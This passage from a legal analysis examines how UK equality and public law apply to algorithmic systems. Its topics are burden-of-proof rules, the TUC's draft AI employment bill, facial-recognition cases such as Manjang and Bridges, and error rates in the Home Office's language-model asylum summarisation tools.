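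The judgment came five months after Allen and Masters completed their report. It confirmed their view that the claimant bears the initial burden but made their next argument harder to win.

### Whether opacity is evidence of discrimination

Allen and Masters argue that a tribunal could infer discrimination from the fact that an employer can't explain how its software works. They rely on *Danfoss* (1989), in which the European Court of Justice considered a Danish company's pay supplements. Employees knew how much they received but not how the company had applied its criteria. The court held that where a pay system totally lacks transparency, the employer must prove that it does not discriminate.

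But the women in *Danfoss* had evidence of a pay gap as well as an opaque pay system. Their union had figures for 157 workers in which the men's average pay was 6.85% higher, and the court required such a difference, across a relatively large number of employees, before the burden would shift. The women couldn't show which criterion had caused the gap. *Danfoss* would therefore help a group of workers who can prove that an algorithm gives women lower ratings but can't find out why. It would not help the claimants in Case Studies A and B unless they first obtained figures.

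In a footnote, Allen and Masters acknowledge a further limit in *Meister* (2012). Galina Meister, a Russian-born engineer, applied twice for a software job in Germany, and the company rejected her both times without an interview or explanation. The court held that she had no right to know whether the company had hired somebody else. It added that a refusal to give any information could help support a presumption of discrimination, along with facts such as her apparent suitability for the job.

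Under both *Meister* and *Efobi*, an employer's silence can strengthen a case that has some other support, but a tribunal need not treat silence alone as enough. A manager who refuses to say why he rejected someone may be concealing the reason, but an employer using a black box may not know it, so its silence is weaker evidence of discrimination. The better argument from *Danfoss* is that workers could never enforce equal pay if a secret system defeated every claim, whether or not the employer understood the system.

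Brexit has weakened that argument. Allen and Masters were right in 2021 that *Danfoss* remained part of British law. EU court decisions from before the end of 2020 still generally bind tribunals interpreting equality law derived from the EU, though the Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court can depart from them. But the general principles of EU law have not applied in Britain since January 2024, and the argument in *Danfoss* depends on one of them, that rights must be effective in practice. The Discrimination Law Association explained in March 2024 how the government had used regulations to preserve several equality rights that would otherwise have lapsed. Those regulations deal with matters such as breastfeeding and equal pay comparisons, but do not address the burden of proof. A claimant can still cite *Danfoss*, but relying on it without some evidence of a disparity would be risky.

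### Reversing the burden

Allen and Masters recommend removing the first stage for "high risk" systems, meaning those that could have legal or similarly significant effects on a worker or applicant. The employer would have to prove from the outset that no discrimination had occurred.

They later turned this into a draft statute, the *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill* (2024), commissioned by the TUC. Colleagues at Cloisters helped, as did an advisory committee that included technology companies' and personnel managers' organisations as well as unions. Clause 29 adds a new subsection (3A) to section 136, for claims that an employer discriminated at work as a result of relying on an AI system. The court must find for the claimant "unless A [the employer] shows that the provision was not contravened". The clause isn't confined to high-risk systems, although recruitment,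 pay, discipline and dismissal count as high-risk under the bill unless the employer proves otherwise.

This would solve Mr Efobi's problem for anyone rejected by software. It would also mean that an allegation alone would require the employer to prove that neither its software nor its staff discriminated. In one of the explanatory notes' examples, software flags a conversation between a white employee and a black employee, and a manager disciplines only the black employee, because of race. The employee blames the software. The employer can prove that the software was not responsible, but it must also prove that the manager did not discriminate, which it cannot do.

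Employers would object that they cannot prove a system they don't understand did not discriminate. *Is the UK's pro-innovation approach to AI regulation sustainable*, a commentary on the bill by the law firm CMS, anticipates this concern. The objection has less force for a large employer defending an indirect discrimination claim. If it has scored 5,000 applicants, it can compare the pass rates of men and women without knowing how the system works. Twelve applicants would be too few for this comparison, and an employer can't compare pass rates by ethnicity or disability if it never recorded them.

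### Suppliers and the audit defence

In 2021 Allen and Masters also proposed that a claimant should be able to sue anyone in the value chain in the employment tribunal. Each defendant could escape liability by showing that it had taken all reasonable steps to prevent the discrimination. They modelled this on the defence in section 109, which they credit with improving workplace culture since 1975. A developer could then be held liable, rather than leaving the employer to take the blame, unless it had tested its model properly.

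The bill does something quite different. It says that decisions by an AI system which an employer deploys "must be treated as done by the employer", so the employer can't blame the software. But new section 136(3B) then gives the employer a defence of its own if it meets three conditions:

- it did not create or modify the system;
- it audited the system for discrimination at each stage of the value chain before using it for high-risk decisions;
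- it had safeguards against discrimination after the audit, including monitored steps to stop staff using the system in a discriminatory way.

Part 9 of the TUC text requires tribunals to consider whether the employer followed official guidance and technical standards, and whether an approved body had certified the system. An employer loses the defence if it uses the system for a purpose it did not envisage when acquiring it.

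The defence removes much of the protection that the reversed burden of proof gives claimants. The TUC's explanatory notes describe a woman who says that her employer's software keeps putting her on inferior projects because of her sex. The employer bought the software, audited it and assesses its effects every year, but cannot explain the allocations. According to the notes, the employer wins, even though the stated purpose of reversing the burden is to prevent claimants from losing simply because a system is opaque.

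The proposed section 136(3B) would leave some claimants worse off than they are now. Under the present law, an employer that itself applies a discriminatory model cannot defend itself by showing that it chose the model carefully. Under section 136(3B), that could be a complete defence even if the claimant had proved that the model discriminated, though strong evidence of discrimination would suggest that the employer's monitoring had failed.

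She might then have nobody else to sue. The TUC text says only that the employer's defence does not prevent others in the value chain from being liable "beyond Part 5 (work)". It creates no new claim against them in the tribunal. An agent, such as a recruitment agency, can use the same defence as the employer. The manager has a separate exemption if he relied on the software "to any extent". The notes apply this exemption to a manager who treated the software's output as one of five factors in a dismissal, and he escapes liability even if his own prejudice influenced the other four.

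The argument for the defence is that it gives employers a strong reason to test software before they use it, which could prevent more discrimination than a right to compensation that few people can use. But the 2021 proposal was better, because it would have given suppliers a similar incentive and still left the claimant with someone to sue.

### Audits, explanations and unlawful processing

The bill only partly adopts the other 2021 recommendations. Allen and Masters had recommended compulsory equality audits that would form part of the assessments data protection law already requires for risky processing, and that workers and their representatives could easily read. Clause 14 requires an employer to assess a high-risk system before using it and at least once a year afterwards. The later assessments must cover the system's effect on people with protected characteristics. The employer must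 share the assessments with its workforce, but a jobseeker is entitled only to a register that states, among other things, whether an assessment exists and when it took place. The full discrimination audit is optional, because an employer needs it only to rely on the defence.

Clause 17 creates a right to a written, personalised explanation within 28 days, unless providing one is "not reasonably practicable". The TUC notes illustrate this exception with a man who says he has never been shown an advert for a nursing job. Explaining why would not be reasonably practicable because the software had analysed more than a million users. His position is almost the same as that of the woman in Case Study A. In 2021 Allen and Masters had said that employers should not use high-risk systems that could not provide an explanation. The bill helps the man in another way, because it extends the Equality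 Act to how employers identify jobseekers and advertise to them, so he could sue without having applied.

The bill does not contain the express ban on discriminatory data processing that Allen and Masters had recommended. They had pursued the ban separately in a legal opinion on *Data: a new direction*, the government's September 2021 consultation on data protection reform. They argued that the consultation paper confused "outcome fairness" with non-discrimination in a way that was "simply wrong in law". For example, an employer might think its outcomes fair if it added points to men's scores until equal numbers of men and women passed, but it would be treating women less favourably because of sex.

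In the opinion, Allen and Masters asked the government to state that processing which leads to discrimination is unlawful. They also asked for a clear rule that organisations may use personal data to check for discrimination, must do so, and must publish the results. Such a rule would help employers that never recorded the information they need to defend themselves. Articles 22A to 22D contain neither the ban nor the rule. Omitting the ban may matter less than Allen and Masters suggest, because the UK GDPR already requires processing to be lawful and fair, and processing that breaches the Equality Act is hard to describe as either. An express ban would mainly make it easier for the ICO to act without waiting for a discrimination claim.

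### The government's position

When the TUC published the bill on 18 April 2024, the Conservative government preferred to have existing regulators apply general principles. It had argued in a 2023 white paper that rigid new legal requirements could hold back innovation. Allen and Masters had replied to that kind of objection in 2021, accepting that businesses would resist unworkable rules but denying that every gain for workers is a loss for employers, since employers also need to know which uses of AI are lawful. The bill makes some concessions to business. Most of it would take effect two years after becoming law, ministers could relax several duties for employers with fewer than ten staff, and companies could test new systems under supervision with some of the rules suspended.

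The bill did not have government backing, as Linklaters' *What might AI regulation in the UK workplace look like* noted. The Labour government that took office in July 2024 issued a *Call for Evidence* on equality law in 2025, with chapters on equal pay, combined discrimination and harassment, but none on AI. In July 2025 a member of the House of Lords cited the TUC's proposals during a debate on workers' rights (Parallel Parliament, *Employment Rights Bill Debate*, 2025). By late 2026 the bill had still not become law, and claimants still had to get past the first stage of section 136.

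## Facial recognition, gig work and asylum decisions

A claimant is more likely to get past that first stage if someone has already measured how often the technology fails, and for whom. Researchers have done this for facial recognition, which compares measurements of a person's face with stored images. In *Facial Recognition Technology*, an article from the first months of the pandemic in 2020, Masters and Allen warned employers that contactless ways of running a workplace could lead to discrimination claims.

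Masters and Allen describe a product that clocks construction workers in and out by scanning their faces. If it let a black woman through the gate more slowly than a white man, or did not work at all for a disabled person, they think "it should be obvious" that this would be unlawful.

Because the employer requires everyone to pass the same facial recognition check, the black woman's claim is for indirect discrimination, which the employer can try to justify. She must also show a real disadvantage. A second's wait at a turnstile might not be enough, but losing pay because the gate clocked her in late would be. The disabled worker has a better claim because he could ask for a swipe card as a reasonable adjustment, and few employers would have a good reason to refuse.

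The evidence of racial disparity depends on whether the system accepts the wrong person (a false match) or rejects the right one (a false non-match). In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government body that tests commercial algorithms, found that false match rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to 100, while false non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. A worker wrongly rejected by a facial recognition check has suffered a false non-match, so the larger disparities in false match rates give her little support.

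The worst recent British figures, also for false matches, come from a National Physical Laboratory test of software that police use to search a national database for a suspect's face. According to results published in December 2025, at one setting the software wrongly returned a match for 0.04% of white subjects, 4.0% of Asian subjects and 5.5% of black subjects. These rates are little guide to the accuracy of facial recognition at an employer's gate, which does a different job.

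Even a small difference can matter if people have to pass the check every working day. If each check wrongly rejects a worker with probability p, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one rejection in n checks is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose, using invented figures, that the failure rate is 0.1% for one group and 0.5% for another. Over 200 independent checks, the gate would lock out about 18% of the first group at least once, and about 63% of the second. Real checks are not independent, because software that has trouble recognising someone's face one day will probably have trouble the next. Fewer people would therefore be locked out, but it would happen to them repeatedly.

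Most of the article is about HireVue's video interviews and sets out the disability claim that Masters and Allen later developed in *Briefings*. The software did not try to identify anyone, so error rates for facial recognition do not apply to it. HireVue announced in January 2021 that it had stopped analysing faces.

Masters and Allen predict that such claims could become the "new equal pay" litigation, with many claimants pooling their information. Their model is the American news organisation ProPublica, which analysed 7,000 risk scores used in criminal cases. It found that the software was nearly twice as likely to wrongly predict reoffending for black defendants as for white defendants.

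They advise employers to audit their systems for discrimination, question suppliers, and work out early what legitimate aim a system serves and whether using it is proportionate. This is sensible because an employer that first thinks about its aim after receiving a claim will have little evidence for it. They also tell employers to comply with Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricted automated decisions whether or not those decisions were discriminatory. They inaccurately describe it as prohibiting discriminatory data processing in some circumstances.

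### Couriers' rankings and selfies

Allen and Masters use an Italian case about Deliveroo, the food delivery company, to show that a ranking system can discriminate indirectly. Deliveroo's riders booked shifts through an app that gave them two scores. One went down if a rider missed a booked shift or cancelled it less than 24 hours ahead. The other went up if the rider worked on weekend evenings, when demand was highest. Riders with the best scores could start booking at 11am on Mondays, while the rest had to wait until 3pm or 5pm and choose from the shifts that remained.

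Deliveroo's scoring system took points from riders who missed work to strike, just as it did from riders who overslept. In December 2020 a court in Bologna held that this was indirect discrimination, because Italian law treats trade union activity as a form of protected personal belief. The court observed that the scores also made no allowance for illness or childcare. Deliveroo already made exceptions for technical faults and accidents at work, so it was able to take account of the reasons for an absence. The court ordered Deliveroo, which had by then stopped using the system, to pay €50,000 to the unions that had brought the case.

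The ruling supports Allen and Masters's general point, but much of it would not apply in Britain. The Equality Act does not protect union activity as such, and a union cannot normally sue in its own name for discrimination against riders. A disabled rider or a mother would have to bring the claim. In *Dobson v North Cumbria Integrated Care* (2021), the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that tribunals must recognise that women still do more of the childcare. A mother could rely on that decision and might not need statistics to prove that point.

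Her claim might still fail because of her contract. Section 83 protects people who have agreed to do the work personally, and in 2023 the Supreme Court gave great weight to British Deliveroo riders' freedom to send a substitute. That case was about collective bargaining, but Deliveroo could use the same fact against a discrimination claim.

Pa Edrissa Manjang's claim gave a British tribunal the chance to consider facial recognition. Manjang, who is black, began delivering for Uber Eats in Oxfordshire in November 2019. The app sometimes asked him for a selfie to confirm he was the account holder. According to the Equality and Human Rights Commission's statement *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog* (2024), Uber Eats removed him from the platform in 2021 after a failed check, telling him it had found "continued mismatches" in his photographs. He claimed indirect race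 discrimination, harassment and victimisation. His barrister was Chris Milsom, a colleague of Masters at Cloisters.

Uber asked the tribunal to strike out the claims or make Manjang pay a deposit to continue them. The tribunal refused after a hearing in May 2022 and largely confirmed its decision in September 2023. A tribunal can strike out a claim that has no reasonable prospect of success, so the refusal meant only that Manjang had an arguable case.

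The parties settled in March 2024, eight months before a 17-day hearing was due to begin. The EHRC did not mention any admission of liability in its statement. Uber told reporters that people reviewed such decisions and that automated facial verification was not the reason Manjang had lost access to his account.

If the case had continued, Manjang would have needed evidence that the checks rejected black couriers more often than white ones. Uber's rejection rates would have been the best evidence, if it had recorded them by ethnicity. If human reviewers had made the final decision, Uber could have argued that the software's error rate was irrelevant.

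The case supports Allen and Masters's complaint that people can't find out what happened to them without suing. Manjang got his account back, but according to the EHRC, Uber Eats never fully explained how. He needed funding from both the EHRC and his union to get even that far.

### Police cameras and the public sector equality duty

Section 149 of the Equality Act imposes the public sector equality duty (PSED) on the police but not on Uber Eats. The duty requires a public authority to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. An authority must therefore consider the risk of discrimination in advance, and a court can find a breach even if nobody has proved that discrimination occurred.

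The leading case on the PSED and AI is *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020). The police had used live facial recognition, in which cameras scan passers-by and software compares their faces with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, objected to the police scanning him in Cardiff before Christmas and again at a protest.

The Court of Appeal held that the force had breached the PSED because it had never tried to satisfy itself that the software was free of unacceptable bias by race or sex. The manufacturer regarded the training data as a trade secret. The court found this understandable but held that it did not excuse the force, which could not delegate its duty. The court made no finding that the software was biased.

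Under *Bridges*, therefore, a black box counts against a public authority that can't find out whether its software discriminates, although it ordinarily makes things harder for the claimant. But the PSED is a duty about process, so a force that tests its software properly and finds a disparity does not breach the duty merely by continuing to use the software, though it may then face a discrimination claim. A breach of the PSED also does not entitle anyone to damages.

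Bridges also won on human rights grounds, because the force's policies left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. Masters and Schona Jolly KC, another Cloisters barrister, wrote in 2023 about how the European Court of Human Rights approaches the same technology. That year, in *Glukhin v Russia*, the court held that Russia had violated a man's rights to private life and freedom of expression. He had carried a cardboard figure of a protester on the Moscow metro, and police had identified him from pictures posted online and then apparently used the metro's cameras to find him.

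A human rights claim like this does not require the claimant to compare groups. Even a perfectly accurate and unbiased system can breach Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, if the rules for using it are too vague.

Shaun Thompson, a community worker, and Silkie Carlo, who runs the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, brought that kind of challenge against the Metropolitan Police in London. CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy* (2026) explains that the system mistook Thompson for his brother, who was on a watchlist, and that officers threatened to arrest Thompson when he refused to give his fingerprints. The EHRC intervened in 2025, arguing that the force's policy was incompatible with human rights law.

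The claimants lost when the High Court upheld the live facial recognition policy on 21 April 2026. *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) explains that the question was whether the policy was clear and foreseeable enough to justify interfering with Convention rights, and that the claimants' narrow framing of the case left significant questions unanswered. Big Brother Watch has since asked the public for money to continue the case (*Facial recognition fight support the appeal*).

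The judgment does not weaken *Bridges* on the PSED. It also contains little about bias, because the court considered the risk of race discrimination "no more than faintly asserted", as quoted in Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment* (2026). Thompson's experience was also poor evidence of racial bias, because brothers often look alike.

The force's figures would have supported a stronger argument. In the year to September 2025 it scanned more than three million faces and recorded ten false alerts, eight of them for black people. The force said this imbalance was not statistically significant, but that depends on what proportion of the people scanned were black. If everyone scanned was equally likely to set off a false alert, the chance of eight or more of the ten being black would be about 1% if 40% of those scanned were black, and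 about 5% if half were. The watchlist also matters, because people are more likely to resemble someone on it if it contains many people of their ethnicity. Even if the choice of watchlist contributed to the imbalance, black passers-by would still be at a disadvantage.

### The Home Office's asylum tools

A legal opinion that Allen and Masters wrote with Joshua Jackson of Doughty Street Chambers covers both strands of *Bridges*, equality and wider public law. The Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation, commissioned it and published it in March 2026 as *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*. It concerns two tools at the Home Office, the ministry that decides asylum claims. Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) summarises claimants' interview transcripts, which can exceed 50 pages. Asylum Policy Search (APS) answers officials' questions about conditions in the country the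 claimant has fled. Both use a large language model to write new text.

The opinion states that ACS summaries were inaccurate 9% of the time in a pilot, and that 5% of APS users were "not confident in tool accuracy". According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), specialists read every ACS summary before any official used it, and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or had information missing. The 5% comes from a survey with 39 responses, so it represents about two people. Allen, Masters and Jackson recognise that it measures users' confidence in APS rather than its accuracy, and criticise the Home Office for not measuring APS's errors at all.

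They could have emphasised the 9% more. The Home Office reported that ACS had no apparent effect on the quality of decisions, but officials in the pilot saw only summaries that specialists had approved, so the pilot could not show what happens when an official receives a bad summary.

Later checks were more worrying. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that in a sample of 203 summaries from April to July 2026, 22% failed an initial assessment. A second review examined 56 summaries and failed 30, which is 15% of the original sample. What counted as a failure is unclear. But if the sample was typical of the estimated 70,000 cases in those months, even the 15% rate would mean about 10,000 failed summaries.

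An error does less harm if the official also reads the transcript. The Home Office says that officials cannot decide a case from the tool alone. Allen, Masters and Jackson reply that if officials still read everything, it is hard to see how the tool saves time. In the pilot, the tool saved an average of 23 minutes, or 32% of the time spent reviewing a transcript. This saving is a reason to suspect that officials skipped some of the reading, but it does not prove it, because a summary may help someone who already knows the case find things in the transcript faster.

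### Bias testing and the equality assessment

The bias testing was limited. For ACS, the Home Office found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality between officials who used the tool and those who did not, but acknowledged that the numbers were too small to test every characteristic fully. Allen, Masters and Jackson call it "unacceptable" to introduce the tools on that basis.

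The numbers were indeed small. Officials using ACS logged 334 cases for all nationalities combined. If ACS made errors in 9% of summaries for one nationality and 18% for another, researchers would need about 225 summaries for each nationality to have an 80% chance of detecting even that large a difference. Comparing outcomes is also an indirect way to look for errors, since a bad summary may not change the decision.

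The Home Office carried out equality impact assessments before the pilots and says they show it complied with the PSED, but it declined to publish them. Allen, Masters and Jackson conclude that they "cannot be satisfied" that the department has complied, since they have not seen the assessments. This is suitably cautious, because the PSED does not require an authority to publish its assessment, and a court could order the department to disclose it. But after *Bridges*, a court would want to know what the department had done to look for bias, and the published evaluation suggests it did little.

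Alex Norris, then the minister responsible, told Parliament in a written answer, *Asylum* (2026), that the department intended to publish an updated assessment once both tools were in use. That is late for a document meant to inform the decision to use them. According to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (2026), all asylum decision-makers had APS from July 2025 and ACS from April 2026.

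### The AI Playbook and justification

The government's *AI Playbook*, published in February 2025, tells departments how to use AI safely and lawfully, for example by testing products fully before deployment and considering whether a simpler technology would do the job. Allen, Masters and Jackson argue that if a department has to justify discrimination under the Equality Act, breaching the Playbook "may well lead to the justification defence failing".

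The Playbook is guidance, and the opinion accepts that departments probably have no general public law duty to follow it. Its argument is about evidence, because a department that never considered an alternative to AI will struggle to prove that no less discriminatory method would have worked. The Court of Appeal took a similar view in *R (Elias) v Secretary of State for Defence* (2006), where the minister had not considered whether a compensation scheme was discriminatory before adopting it. But a court decides for itself whether a measure is proportionate, so a department's compliance with the Playbook would not settle the case either way.

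Norris told Parliament in April 2026 that the department follows government guidance on AI, but that the asylum pilots predated the Playbook. The pilots ended in December 2024, two months before the Playbook's publication. This timing does not explain the later decisions to give the tools to all caseworkers.

The argument faces a bigger obstacle in asylum cases. A claimant must first establish discrimination that calls for justification, and Schedule 3 to the Equality Act disapplies many of the Act's protections in immigration matters. The opinion mentions this only in a footnote. One exception covers some differences in treatment by nationality or ethnic origin. One would expect such differences if a language model summarised some cultures' accounts less accurately than others. Schedule 18 also narrows the PSED for immigration functions, although the department must still have due regard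 to the need to eliminate discrimination.

The opinion's stronger points come from general public law, which requires officials to consider all the relevant evidence and to follow a fair procedure. Allen, Masters and Jackson say that claimants have a right to know that the Home Office is using AI on their claims, and to see the summaries so that they can correct mistakes. They think that failing to tell claimants is likely to be unlawful. When asked about this, Norris said that the department does not release details of its processes or tools to claimants, and that AI had not changed this.

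The opinion also urged the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, who monitors the Home Office, to examine the tools. In October 2026 the magazine WIRED reported that the inspector was considering doing so. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) quotes the Home Office as saying in response that trained caseworkers make the decisions and use AI only to help them navigate interview records and policy information. An inspector could ask for the failed summaries and compare them with the transcripts, which claimants cannot do if they don't know a summary exists.
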